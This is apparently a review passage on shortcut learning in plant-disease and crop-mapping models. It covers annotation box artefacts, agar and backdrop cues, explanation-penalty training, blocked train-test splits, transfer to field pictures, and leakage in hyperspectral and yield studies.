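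The detector scored highest on mosaic virus, even though that class had the fewest boxes, 593. Its average precision was 0.7609 on mosaic virus, compared with 0.5668 on the next best class. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector finds the objects of a class without false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the annotator's box enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score here is an average over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95.

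To test whether the high score reflected a shortcut, Wang ran the detector on 5,156 pictures of cassava, maize and tomato. The detector drew 12,221 boxes, all of them false alarms because the pictures contain no grapes. It labeled 65.7% of the boxes as mosaic virus, although that class made up only 4.9% of the training boxes. Raising the confidence threshold did not solve the problem, since 1,408 pictures still had a mosaic box with a confidence above 0.5.

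Wang then changed the training boxes but not the pictures, and retrained. In the main experiment, Wang shrank each mosaic box to the central quarter of its area, which reduced the median box size from 43.16% of the picture to 10.79%. The mottling covers the whole leaf, so the smaller box still contained diseased tissue.

| Change to the training boxes | False mosaic boxes | False botrytis boxes | All false boxes |
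|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,379 | 3,537 | 9,176 |
| Mosaic boxes shrunk | 1,805 | about 3,660 | 5,971 |
| Mosaic class removed | 0 | 5,350 | 7,056 |
| Botrytis boxes shrunk | about 2,990 | about 560 | 3,956 |
| Black rot boxes merged into large ones | 3,718 | not reported | about 7,430 |

(The unaltered detector has fewer false boxes here than the 12,221 above because Wang used a faster, lower-resolution way of loading the pictures for these comparisons.)

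Shrinking the mosaic training boxes cut false mosaic boxes by 66% and hardly affected botrytis. Average precision for mosaic fell from 0.7609 to 0.4552, while scores for the other five classes changed less than they did between random seeds. Mosaic still accounted for 30% of the false boxes, about six times its share of the training boxes, so box size explains only part of the problem. Removing the class worked less well, because the model then labeled many of the false boxes as botrytis or downy mildew.

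### The placebo and the reverse experiment

Shrinking the botrytis training boxes was meant as a placebo control, because the mosaic result would mean little if changing any boxes reduced false alarms. False botrytis boxes fell by 84%, and Wang concludes that the effect is specific to the class whose boxes change. But false mosaic boxes also fell by 44%, although the mosaic training boxes were unchanged. That is two-thirds of the reduction from shrinking the mosaic training boxes, so the control only partly supports Wang's conclusion.

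Botrytis was also a poor placebo because it had the second-largest boxes and the second-most false alarms. Shrinking the boxes of a class that rarely caused false alarms would have been closer to a true placebo.

Some of these changes could be due to chance. Wang trained the original detector with five seeds but each altered version only once, and reports how much average precision varied between seeds but not how much the number of false boxes did. Running the other four original detectors on the pictures without grapes would show whether a 44% fall is unusual, without any more training.

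The last experiment reversed the manipulation, using black rot, which had the smallest boxes and almost no false alarms. In each picture, Wang replaced all the black rot boxes with one box large enough to enclose them. The median box grew from 0.57% of the picture to 40.37%, and the number of boxes fell from 4,237 to 476, close to the figures for mosaic. If large boxes were enough to create the shortcut, the model should now have produced false alarms for black rot too.

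Before the training finished, Wang wrote down how to interpret the result in the header of the analysis script, which is a weaker safeguard than a public registry. A black rot share above 10% of the false boxes, with a marked fall for mosaic, would support the idea, and a share below 2% with mosaic unchanged would refute it. The retrained detector drew no black rot boxes on the 5,156 pictures. Even when Wang lowered the confidence threshold to 0.001 on a sample of 860, the highest confidence for black rot was 0.009. The prediction about black rot clearly failed, although the result did not fully meet the criteria for refutation because false mosaic boxes fell by 31%.

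Wang therefore narrowed the claim. Box size can strengthen or weaken a class's existing tendency to attract false alarms, but large boxes alone are not enough to create that tendency.

### Do smaller boxes just make the test harder?

The fall in average precision is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the same error in position costs more when the box is small. In a picture 640 pixels wide, a square box covering 43% of the area has sides of about 420 pixels, and shrinking it to a quarter of its area leaves sides of 210. If the detector places each box 40 pixels too far to the right, the overlaps are

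large box: (420 − 40) / (420 + 40) = 0.83

small box: (210 − 40) / (210 + 40) = 0.68

The large box meets seven of the ten required overlaps, and the shrunken box meets only four. The shrunken box is also harder to place because its edges cross the middle of a leaf, where nothing visible marks them.

The reverse experiment, which enlarged the black rot boxes, supports the same conclusion. It raised that class's average precision from 0.5668 to 0.8547 and produced no false alarms on other crops. Large boxes can therefore produce a high score without causing this kind of failure, and the drop for mosaic may be the same effect in reverse.

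Wang acknowledges the problem but argues that a harder task can't explain the 66% fall in false alarms on other crops. The harder task might explain some of the fall, because a detector trained on a harder class will probably give that class lower confidence scores everywhere, so fewer of its boxes will pass a fixed threshold of 0.25. Wang could check this by setting each detector's threshold so that both find the same share of real mosaic leaves, then comparing their false alarms.

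It's also unclear which image cue the detector relied on. The amount of green in a picture barely predicted whether the detector would report mosaic, though Wang had first suspected large green areas. The false mosaic boxes were also small, with a median of 3.8% of the picture, so the detector was not simply boxing every leaf. Cassava and tomato have their own mosaic diseases, which also mottle leaves, so in some of the false alarms the detector may have found real mottling on the wrong crop. Breaking the false boxes down by crop or disease would test this, but Wang doesn't do so.

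The study is a single-author preprint about one dataset, uploaded by an anonymous user, that includes pictures pasted together from several photographs. Its best-supported result is that changing how people draw boxes can greatly change a detector's false alarms while barely changing most of its ordinary test scores. Anyone can check for uneven boxes before training, because the annotation files contain the box sizes.

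### Sugar beet discs on agar

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, changed the training procedure instead of the labels. They sprayed sugar beet plants with spores of *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that causes leaf spots, then cut two-centimetre discs from the leaves and laid them on agar, a nutrient gel. They photographed each disc on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of light, including some beyond the visible range. The dataset had 2,410 images, 504 of them from untreated plants. The researchers kept all images of one disc in the same data split.

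The network had to separate healthy discs from inoculated ones, only about half of which had visible spots. Its average class accuracy was 99%, compared with 89% for a second network that received only the red, green and blue bands.

The researchers thought 99% was suspiciously high for such a difficult task. They drew Grad-CAM maps and grouped them by similarity, as Kierdorf and Roscher later did for cauliflowers. The maps highlighted the leaf tissue for healthy discs but the agar for inoculated ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under healthy and inoculated discs reflected light differently, so the cue was real. The fungus may have changed the agar, but the cue would be useless in a field, where no leaf lies on agar.

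A plant biologist examined the maps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. The researchers implemented this rule by giving every image a mask that separated tissue from background. They describe their approach as an interactive dialogue between scientist and network, but here they simulated the dialogue by applying the one rule to all the images.

### A training penalty for explanations on the background

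The researchers then retrained the network from the same starting values with an extra term in the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ cₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂(Σₖ cₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂hₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. For image n and class k, y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the other, ŷ is the probability the network gives that class, and c is a weight that compensates for unequal class sizes. The last term discourages large values of the network's parameters, θ.

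The middle term is new. Here, h is the value of the last convolutional layer at position j, and the fraction with ∂ is a gradient, as in Grad-CAM. The mask A is 1 on the background and 0 on the tissue, so only gradients on the background add to the loss. λ₁ sets their weight.

For example, suppose the slope at one background position is 0.3 and λ₁ is 20, the value the researchers used for the hyperspectral network. That position adds 20 × 0.3² = 1.8 to the loss, while the same slope on the tissue would add nothing. With class weights of 1, giving the right class a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. Training can therefore reduce the loss much more by flattening the background slope than by making the right class slightly more probable.

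After retraining, the hyperspectral network's hot regions were on the tissue for both classes, and often on the leaf spots for inoculated discs. The researchers had no images without the agar cue, so they also tested both versions of the network after replacing everything around the leaf with a uniform average value.

| Test images (hyperspectral) | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
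| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

Replacing the backgrounds gives better evidence than the maps because it shows how the networks' answers change. In the harder version of this test, the uncorrected network did no better than always giving the same answer, while the corrected one was still right 82% of the time.

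However, the corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have been relying partly on the agar, or it may have done worse because the uniform background was unlike anything in training. The maps showed no reliance on the background, so they don't help decide between these explanations. The researchers had also chosen λ₁ by checking which value produced good maps, so the maps were bound to look good.

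The correction lowered accuracy on the original images by four percentage points, although some of the lost accuracy had come from the agar and would not have helped in a field. Training took 200 to 280 passes through the data instead of 100, and every image needed a mask. The correction also failed for the network with only three colour bands. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no value of λ₁ between 0.1 and 1,000 made it ignore the background in every run. Schramowski and colleagues suggest that this network had less useful information from the leaf, since the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on light outside the visible range. A grower's phone or ordinary drone camera also records only three colour bands.

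The mask cannot correct for misleading cues on the tissue itself. The inoculated plants were sprayed and then kept in plastic bags at 100% humidity for 48 hours, while the healthy discs came from untreated plants. If the humidity left a mark on the leaves, the corrected network could have learned to recognise the treatment as well as the disease. Spraying and bagging the healthy plants in the same way, but without the fungus, would have prevented this.

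### How a penalty can move the map but not the reason

A penalty on slopes reduces the network's response to small changes in a cue, but the network can still depend heavily on that cue. Suppose it labels a leaf diseased whenever the background brightness is below 100. At a brightness of 60 or 140, the slope is zero because a small change in brightness doesn't change the label. The penalty would be almost zero for most images, even though brightness determines every diagnosis.

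The last layer's grid is coarse, so a position over the edge of the leaf can also carry information about the agar beside it. The mask permits gradients at that position, so the map will show a hot region on the leaf even if the model is using the agar.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that other researchers have built networks whose maps can show almost anything while their predictions stay the same. Anders, Weber and colleagues conclude that penalties of this kind don't guarantee that a network will use the right features.

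Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured how often the map and the network's behaviour disagree. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The cue matched the class in up to 95% of the training pictures. They then trained networks with several remedies and tested them on pictures in which the cue was random.

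Penalising or aligning the explanations raised the share of the map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies of the pictures with everything but the clothing removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but improved the maps less. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each remedy by its accuracy on the same test pictures. The pictures are also much simpler than a crop canopy. But the comparison controls the cue exactly, which no crop study has done for these remedies, and it shows that the map can improve a lot while accuracy barely changes.

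People's trust in a model depends partly on the explanations they see. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated system learning to classify simple patterns. Those who saw explanations that settled on a wrong rule trusted the system less than those who saw correct explanations, although its answers were the same. A penalty that improves only the explanations could therefore make people trust a model more without making it more reliable.

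### What each remedy can remove

Cutting out the background removes soil, backdrops and neighbouring plants but not capture bias from light or blur, as Noyan argued. If clouds halve a picture's brightness, a leaf pixel with a value of 120 becomes 60. Setting the soil pixels to zero doesn't change that value, so a network can still detect the overcast light from the leaf.

Dembinsky and colleagues found the same limit. Showing the network only the clothing helped most when the cue was a corner square or a strongly matching background. It helped less, and less consistently, when the cue was a colour cast, which also covered the clothing.

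For light and blur, the experiment has to change how the cue is linked to the label. The simplest way is to collect balanced data, with the same proportion of healthy leaves as diseased leaves photographed on overcast days. When taking new photographs isn't possible, software can make the cue vary independently of the label. Randomly brightening and darkening the training pictures weakens a brightness cue, but not the other effects of sunshine. Software can also blur sharp pictures, but it can't restore lesion detail in blurred ones.

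Anders and colleagues propose adding a cue, if someone can isolate it, to pictures of every class so that it no longer indicates the class. They prefer this to deleting the affected pictures, because deletion also discards useful examples. In an experiment with small pictures of clothing, Schramowski and colleagues made copies in which random values replaced a misleading patch. One copy per picture raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%, the same accuracy as with a penalty on the model's explanations.

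| Remedy | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting out the background | Soil, backdrops, neighbouring plants | Light, blur, camera colour, other cues on the leaf |
| Replacing the background at random | The link between scene and label | The same cues on the leaf |
| Penalising explanations | Some reliance on cues in a known place | Cues spread over the whole picture, and reliance that the explanation misses |
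| Balancing the collection | Any cue the collectors balance, including light and blur | Cues that nobody thought to balance |
| Redrawing boxes to one standard | Links between annotation style and class | Misleading cues in the pictures |

### Remedies tested on other farms

Few crop studies test a remedy on pictures from farms outside the training set. Molhi and colleagues, for example, trained on leaves with mixed backgrounds but tested only on PlantVillage. But in an earlier paper, *AOP* (2019), Saikawa, Cap and colleagues separated cucumber leaves from their backgrounds before diagnosis and reported a 12.2% improvement in accuracy on pictures from new farms.

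That result did not hold up well in a larger test. Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi (2025), in *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples*, cite later work by Shibuya and colleagues on more than 220,000 pictures, in which removing the background helped only a little. Nogami and colleagues suggest that the leaves themselves carry traits of their field, such as the variety and the way symptoms develop there. Masking the background would leave those traits in place, which could explain the small benefit. But the two studies also used different pictures, so the background may have mattered more in the earlier collection.

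Measuring the effect of background removal requires comparing the same pictures with and without their backgrounds. *Impacts of Background Removal on Convolutional Neural Networks for Plant Disease Classification* (KC, Yin and colleagues, 2021) lists an accuracy of 87.12% with cluttered backgrounds and 93.57% with the backgrounds removed. But the first figure is for two classes and 1,262 pictures, and the second is for eight classes and 4,558 pictures, so the difference does not measure that effect.

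Adding pictures from the field has produced much larger gains. In *AgriPath* (2026), convolutional networks trained only on laboratory pictures had an F1 below 7 out of 100 on field pictures. Those trained on both kinds reached about 70 to 75, and those trained only on field pictures reached up to 78.8, so the laboratory pictures do not seem to have helped in the field. Field pictures differ from laboratory ones in background, light and symptoms, so these scores do not isolate the effect of any one cue.

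Nogami and colleagues tested how much a few pictures from the place of use can help. They used 223,073 pictures of cucumber, tomato and eggplant leaves from 23 fields. The training and test pictures came from different fields or, for a few diseases, from different seasons. They then added ten labelled pictures per class from the test fields to the training set and excluded them from the test.

| Training method | Cucumber F1 | Tomato F1 | Eggplant F1 |
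|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures from the test fields | 47.7 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| Ten per class, mixed into the training set | 64.9 | 72.1 | 81.9 |
| Ten per class, used to retrain the last layer | 68.4 | 77.1 | 84.5 |
| Ten per class, with the new method | 77.2 | 78.3 | 85.2 |

The new method trains the network to produce similar internal representations for pictures of the same disease and different ones for pictures of different diseases. It compares each training picture with one example from every class, and 70% of the time it draws that example from the test fields. Ten pictures from the test fields can therefore influence the training even though the other fields supply thousands.

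Most of the benefit came from simply having the ten pictures. Retraining only the last layer, a much simpler method, came within about one point of the new method on tomato and eggplant. The new method had a large advantage only on cucumber. The researchers also appear to have chosen the 70% setting based on its results on the test fields, which would slightly favour their method.

Labelling ten leaves per disease is little work for a grower, given gains of this size. But the experiment doesn't show that the network stopped using misleading cues. The extra pictures came from the same fields as the test pictures, so the network may have learned the soil, light and leaf traits of those fields as new shortcuts. Testing the adapted network on a field that supplied none of its training pictures would show whether it recognises disease better in general or only in the fields it was trained on.

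## Tests on new fields, seasons and cameras

A model that diagnoses disease from soil colour will keep scoring well until someone tests it on a field where soil colour no longer predicts the disease. A random split rarely provides such a field, because it can put photographs of the same plant, plants from the same plot, or overlapping pieces of a satellite image in both the training and test sets.

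### Blocked splits

A *blocked split* assigns whole groups of pictures to either the training set or the test set. The choice of group determines which shortcuts the test can expose.

| Kept out of training | Cues that stop helping | Cues that can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fields | Soil, neighbouring plants, near-identical pictures | Season, camera, the farm's usual variety |
| Whole farms | The same, plus the farm's variety, row spacing and equipment | Season, a camera that several farms share |
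| Whole seasons | That year's weather, light and flight dates | Lasting features of the place |
| All pictures from one camera | Sharpness, colour and resolution | Field and season, if both cameras recorded the same ones |

For example, suppose a dataset contains pictures of 100 plants from each of ten fields. In five of the fields, 90 of the plants are diseased, and in the other five, 90 are healthy. Model A identifies each training field by its soil and predicts that field's more common label. In an unfamiliar field, it always predicts "diseased". Model B classifies plants by their lesions, regardless of the soil, and is correct for 80% of the plants in every field.

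With a random split, every field is in the training set, so model A is right 90% of the time. For the blocked split, we keep one mostly diseased field and one mostly healthy field out of the training set. Model A now gets 90 plants right in the first field and 10 in the second, or 100 out of 200.

| Model | Random split | Blocked split |
|---|---|---|
| A (soil) | 90% | 50% |
| B (lesions) | 80% | 80% |

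The random split overstates model A's accuracy and ranks the worse of the two models higher, so a developer who relied on it would release that model.

Blocking, which keeps whole fields out of training, makes the test less precise because a test on two fields has a sample size of two, even if they supply thousands of pictures. Repeating the test with different fields kept out helps, but measuring how much accuracy varies between fields requires more of them.

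Keeping duplicate pictures on the same side of the train-test split is a weaker safeguard. *CropCop* (2026) does this with known duplicates and their close relatives for a model covering 120 classes of plant health. The training and test pictures still come from one pool, and the label can be predicted from metadata, from picture borders and from low-detail versions of the pictures. The paper acknowledges that its split "does not create a new acquisition domain" and describes the model as a recognition system that has passed internal tests, not as a field diagnostic.

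### PlantVillage networks on pictures from elsewhere

Mohanty and colleagues reported the best-known fall in accuracy in 2016. After their networks reached 99.35% accuracy on PlantVillage, they collected two more sets of 121 and 119 pictures from an image search engine and an online library of plant pictures, and checked them by eye. The networks named the right crop and disease for 31.40% of the first set and 31.69% of the second, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

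Both figures are rough, because on sets this small chance alone could move the accuracy by about eight percentage points either way. The researchers also compared 60 training configurations and report a different best network for each set. If they chose each network by its score on that set, the figures would be slightly too high.

Some of the network's errors came from misidentifying the crop, which a grower already knows. When the researchers supplied the crop's identity and excluded crops with only one class, accuracy rose to 47.8% on the first set and 54.5% on the second, compared with 22.5% and 31.4% for guessing under the same conditions.

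Mohanty and colleagues blamed a lack of variety in the training pictures and expected that more, and more varied, data would be enough to fix the problem. Noyan suggests instead that the collection is biased, in which case more data might not help.

In the 2016 results, the best network lost less than a percentage point when the backgrounds were removed. The same processing also corrected colour casts, which had been very strong in parts of the collection. The network could therefore do without the backdrop and the colour cast, but it may still have used them when they were available, so the small loss doesn't rule out bias.

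Mohanty and colleagues also trained a network on only 20% of the pictures, and it was 98.21% accurate on the remaining 80%. They took this as evidence that their networks were not overfitting (learning details that hold only for the training pictures). But a link between backdrop and disease holds throughout the collection, and a network may need few examples to learn it.

If Noyan's explanation is right, models trained on PlantVillage will lose a lot of accuracy even on new pictures taken under similar conditions. Someone could test this by photographing fresh single leaves on grey and black card, in sun and under cloud, with every class under every combination. If the models stayed near 99% on these pictures and failed only on pictures taken in the field, the problem was a lack of variety in their training pictures. If they failed on the new card pictures too, they had probably relied on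 links between class and conditions, provided that the new leaves had similar crop varieties and symptoms to those in PlantVillage.

Adding two batches of training pictures would also help to separate the explanations. One batch would repeat the original sessions, with the same conditions for each class, and the other would mix the conditions across classes. If the original collection was biased, the first batch would improve the model only a little, and the second would improve it much more.

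In practice, the two sides disagree less than it seems. Noyan accepts that new pictures can reduce the bias if collectors take great care, and pictures from many farms would usually both add variety and weaken misleading links. The large gains from field pictures in *AgriPath* therefore do not show which explanation is right.

### Vision transformers and CLIP on potato leaves

Newer networks have done better outside the laboratory. In *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025) trained seven networks on 2,152 PlantVillage pictures of potato leaves with early blight, late blight or no disease. They tested the networks on 945 pictures from a farmers' phone application, Africa, Peru and the internet. The test pictures varied in background, light and camera.

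They also tested two versions of CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match pictures with captions, without training either version on PlantVillage for this task. The researchers wrote six descriptions of each condition, such as a leaf with concentric brown spots and yellow halos. CLIP converts each description and picture to a list of numbers, and the software measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. It then adds up the six similarities for each condition and chooses the condition with the highest total.

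| Model | Type | Parameters | Average F1 on field pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 25.5 million | 30.2% |
| InceptionV3 | Convolutional | 23.8 million | 32.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Convolutional | 5.3 million | 33.7% |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 28 million | 35.2% |
| ViT-B-32 | Transformer | 86 million | 47.1% |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 50 million | 52.7% |
| ViT-B-16 | Transformer | 86 million | 61.4% |
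| CLIP-ViT-B-32 | Vision-language | 149 million | 56.6% |
| CLIP-ViT-B-16 | Vision-language | 149 million | 66.3% |

The convolutional networks did very badly. With these class sizes, guessing evenly among the three conditions would give an average F1 of about 32%, which is in the middle of the networks' range. They were somewhat better than guessing at finding the pictures in each class, with an average of 41% to 45% compared with 33%. Results also varied a lot between training runs, with EfficientNet-B0 scoring from 14% to 48% depending on which fifth of the data the researchers left out.

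Benabbas and colleagues credit the transformers' attention, which compares all parts of a picture. Attention can't be the whole explanation, because Swin-T also uses it and scored about the same as the convolutional networks, which are no larger. The two ViT models have the same number of parameters, but the one that cuts the picture into smaller pieces scored 14 points higher. Smaller pieces may make small lesions easier to detect.

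CLIP had a higher F1 than ViT-B-16, but ViT-B-16 had a higher area under the curve, at 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80. The area under the curve is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen picture of a condition higher for that condition than a randomly chosen picture of something else, so guessing gives 0.5. A model that ranks pictures well but often names the wrong class may have badly placed cut-offs. Healthy leaves made up 7% of the training pictures and 28% of the test pictures, which could cause this problem. Resetting the cut-offs using a few labelled field pictures might recover some of the lost accuracy without retraining the network.

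CLIP was not fine-tuned on PlantVillage's labels, so it could not learn from them to use the backdrops as a shortcut to the disease. It still scored higher than every network trained on 2,152 labelled leaves. But CLIP also differs from those networks in size and pretraining. A fairer comparison would fine-tune CLIP's own image network on PlantVillage and test it on the same field pictures. A score below the 66.3% CLIP reached without fine-tuning would mean that training on the laboratory pictures had made it worse at recognising disease in the field.

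CLIP may also have had an advantage on the 281 test pictures from the internet, because its original training data, a very large collection of captioned pictures, might include some of them. Separate scores for the four sources would show whether it did equally well on the phone pictures. But 66.3% is a poor guide to what vision-language models can do now, because CLIP dates from 2021 and current models are far more capable.

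### Does larger pretraining close the gap?

Models rank similarly on drone pictures of broad-leaved dock, a weed. *Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images* (2026) compares ResNets with DINOv2 and DINOv3, two families of transformers trained on many unlabelled pictures. The ResNets did worst on pictures from new conditions. Retraining more of a network's layers improved its score on pictures like the training ones but did not make it robust to new conditions.

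The ResNets improved substantially only with moment matching, a method that trains a network to produce internal values with similar statistics for old and new pictures. The best model was a large DINOv3 trained with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. It found more than 80% of the weeds on the typical flight.

A small DINOv3 whose pretrained layers were frozen had about the same median F1 as a ResNet101 with moment matching, but the two models had quite different balances of missed weeds and false alarms. This difference matters to farmers because missed weeds spread and false alarms waste herbicide.

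Larger pretraining therefore seems to narrow the performance gap between familiar and new conditions without closing it. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from pretraining, since the better models also tend to be larger and have a different design. *CropCop* acknowledges that it could not isolate the benefit of DINOv3, because its reference network started from DINOv3 and performed strongly but had no matching network without it for comparison. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would need to train one design from several starting points and test all the versions on the same unseen farms.

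Even that comparison would not establish the cause of any improvement. A pretrained network may rely less on misleading cues, or it may just handle unusual light and angles better. The potato study's results for general-purpose networks are also not evidence about foundation models trained on agricultural pictures, which may do better or may inherit the biases of agricultural collections.

### Crop maps from a single scene

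Leakage can be especially severe in crop mapping, because the whole dataset may be one image from an aircraft or satellite. Dabo, Linardi and Paris (2026), in *Rethinking HyperSpectral Image Classification (HSIC) Benchmark with Explainability (xAI)*, studied networks that classify the crop or land cover at each pixel. To classify a pixel, the network receives a small square of pixels around it. If the square is seven pixels wide, the squares around two adjacent pixels share 42 of their 49 pixels.

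In the usual random split, the researchers trained on 30% of the labelled pixels. A test pixel surrounded by labelled pixels then has a 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94% chance of having at least one of its eight neighbours in the training set. When it does, the network has already been trained on most of the test square, usually with the same label as the test pixel.

Drawing a line between training and test areas only partly solves this, because squares near the line still overlap. Dabo and colleagues trained on the right side of each scene, tested on the left, and masked a strip along the boundary half as wide as a square. Nearby land also tends to have similar soil and crops (spatial autocorrelation), and distance between the two areas reduces that similarity. The team compared the two splits on three scenes, two of them farmland.

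| Network | Indian Pines: random | Indian Pines: separated | Salinas: random | Salinas: separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN (convolutional) | 100% | 65% | 100% | 83% |
| 3D CNN (convolutional) | 96% | 53% | 99% | 86% |
| DSFormer (transformer) | 99% | 45% | 100% | 85% |
| ViT (transformer) | 95% | 45% | 99% | 82% |
| SpectralFormer (transformer) | 96% | 39% | 99% | 83% |

The separated networks did worse even though they had more training data, with 70% of the labelled pixels at Indian Pines and 60% at Salinas. The drops are also much larger than the maximum of about 10% that Dabo and colleagues cite from earlier studies. Some of the difference may come from their stricter split, and some from real differences between the two sides of a scene.

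At Indian Pines the transformers lost more accuracy than the convolutional networks, the opposite of the potato result. These transformers probably had no pretraining on ordinary photographs, since each pixel in the scene has 200 bands of light and a photograph's pixels have three. This fits the idea that pretraining matters more than attention, although one scene is weak evidence.

The researchers also checked whether the split changed what the networks used. They replaced the centre pixel with zeros and measured

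effect = average probability of the right class with the full square − average probability with the centre blanked

The effect is the fall in the average, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 is an effect of 0.30. The effect was close to zero for networks trained on the random split and positive for those trained on separated areas. Maps of the important pixels were also more concentrated on the centre after training on separated areas.

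Dabo and colleagues conclude that the random split encourages networks to rely on the surroundings. The split clearly affected the networks' behaviour, but a network whose output changes little when it loses the centre pixel is not necessarily using a shortcut. In a large maize field, the neighbouring pixels are also maize, so a network can legitimately recognise the crop from them. A network that is almost certain of its answer may also barely react to losing one pixel out of 49.

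Training and test areas in the same scene share a date, a sensor and the weather, so even when the areas are kept separate, the scores may overstate how well a model would perform on another farm or in another year.

### Yield estimates that depend on place and trend

Researchers usually test yield models on years left out of training, which is stricter than a random split but leaves one large cue in place. *Estimating and understanding crop yields with explainable deep learning* (Wolanin, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2020) modeled wheat yields in 143 Indian districts from 2001 to 2013. The networks used daily weather data and satellite measures of plant growth for each district, not pictures. The researchers left out each year in turn and trained on the other twelve.

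They scored the estimates by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(actual − estimated)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

Perfect estimates score 1, and estimating the overall mean every time scores 0. A baseline for comparison uses no weather or plant data and gives each district its own average from the other years.

| Estimate | All years | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| District's average from other years | 0.812 | 0.288 |
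| Best network without the district's identity | 0.788 | 0.625 |
| Best network with the district's identity | 0.868 | 0.743 |

Over all years, the simple average beat every model that was not given the district, because most of the variation in yield was between places. In 2012, when yields were unusually high, the average predicted poorly and the satellite and weather data were clearly useful. A score pooled over ordinary years would have hidden most of this advantage.

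Networks that weren't given the district's identity also did very well when their only input was day length, which contains no information about the condition of the crop. Wolanin and colleagues suggest that the networks were using day length to identify the district, since both yield and day length vary with latitude. Testing on a year left out of training can't reveal this, because a district has the same day lengths every year. A better test would leave out districts, ideally a whole region of them, since neighbouring districts have almost the same day length.

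Location helps a model estimate an average harvest. Relying on location becomes a problem when a government uses the model to warn of a bad year, because a model that mostly identifies the district will predict a normal harvest even then.

Wolanin and colleagues also mapped how much each day of the season contributed to the networks' yield estimates. The contributions mostly followed the growing cycle and dipped on days with little sunlight. To test what drove the estimates, they took the 2006 data for the district of Patiala and replaced one weather series at a time with its 2012 values. The estimated yield rose most with the 2012 maximum temperatures, then with the 2012 sunlight, and only slightly with the 2012 rainfall.

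Swapping inputs is a stronger test than reading the map, but the swapped series may describe weather that never occurs, such as one year's clouds with another year's heat. Clouds can also confound the results because they both reduce sunlight and keep nights warm. A network that receives only night temperatures can therefore appear to show that warm nights damage wheat when the cause is lack of light.

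In *Interpretability of deep learning models for crop yield forecasting*, Paudel, de Wit and colleagues (2023) found a similar dependence on background information in Europe. They forecast wheat and maize yields in up to five countries and tested on the most recent 30% of years. In France, where they examined the networks' inputs, the recent yield trend influenced the forecasts most, followed by fixed features of the region such as soil and elevation. The current season's weather and plant growth had little influence.

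Crop experts mostly agreed with this order, because yields rarely move far from the trend. The forecasts were less useful when yields did move away from it. The wheat model did not predict the heavy losses in northern France in 2016, and the maize models were not significantly better than a line drawn through the previous five years' yields.

The wheat network also associated more irrigated land with lower yields, although the experts had expected the opposite. After discussing it, they agreed that irrigation is common in the south of France, where wheat yields are low. The network was probably using irrigation as a sign of location. Irrigating a northern field would not lower its yield, so the association would mislead anyone who used the model to decide where to irrigate. Experts can also readily explain a surprising result once they have seen it, so their later agreement is weak evidence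 that the network is right.

Estimating yield within fields reduces reliance on regional averages. Najjar, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Sub-Field Level Crop Yield Prediction using Remote Sensing*, used harvest maps with ten-metre pixels from 1,061 fields in Argentina, Uruguay and Germany. The growth stages that most influenced their networks closely matched the agronomic literature. But those stages also depended on which satellite dates the researchers included, a choice that has no effect on the crop's biology.

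Najjar and colleagues also had to prevent an artefact caused by missing satellite images, which they had filled with the placeholder −1. Some attribution methods hide a date by replacing its values with averages. On a missing date, this would replace the placeholder with realistic plant data, and the large change could make an empty date look important. They therefore kept the placeholder on those dates. Some of the 1,061 fields are the same field in different years, so splitting such data by field also requires keeping all of a field's years together.

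### What a fall in accuracy can mean

A model that loses accuracy on a new farm has failed to transfer, but the loss alone does not show that it used a shortcut. The new plants may be a variety with different leaves, or their symptoms may be milder. Benabbas and colleagues describe a potato leaf with early blight that CLIP classified as healthy. The picture did not show the symptoms clearly, so a model that relied only on symptoms would probably have made the same mistake.

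A change in how common the disease is can lower accuracy without any change in the model's performance on either kind of leaf. Suppose a model correctly identifies 95% of diseased leaves and 80% of healthy ones. In a collection where 90% of the leaves are diseased, its accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%

On a farm where only 10% are diseased, it is

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 80% = 81.5%

Overall accuracy falls by 12 points, but the average class accuracy is 87.5% in both places. Reporting accuracy for each class avoids this confusion.

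Class frequencies do not explain all the errors in the potato study. The convolutional networks often labelled late blight as early blight, although the training set had exactly 1,000 pictures of each. The networks may have relied on a cue in the backdrop, or late blight may look different on a whole plant in Peru than on a single leaf against grey card.

A researcher could separate these possibilities by photographing a leaf on the plant, then picking it and photographing it on grey card with the same camera a minute later. The variety, disease and severity would be the same in both pictures, so if the model's diagnosis changed, the cause would have to be the scene, the light or the way the leaf was presented. If the model was wrong about both pictures, the leaf itself would be a more likely cause than the backdrop.

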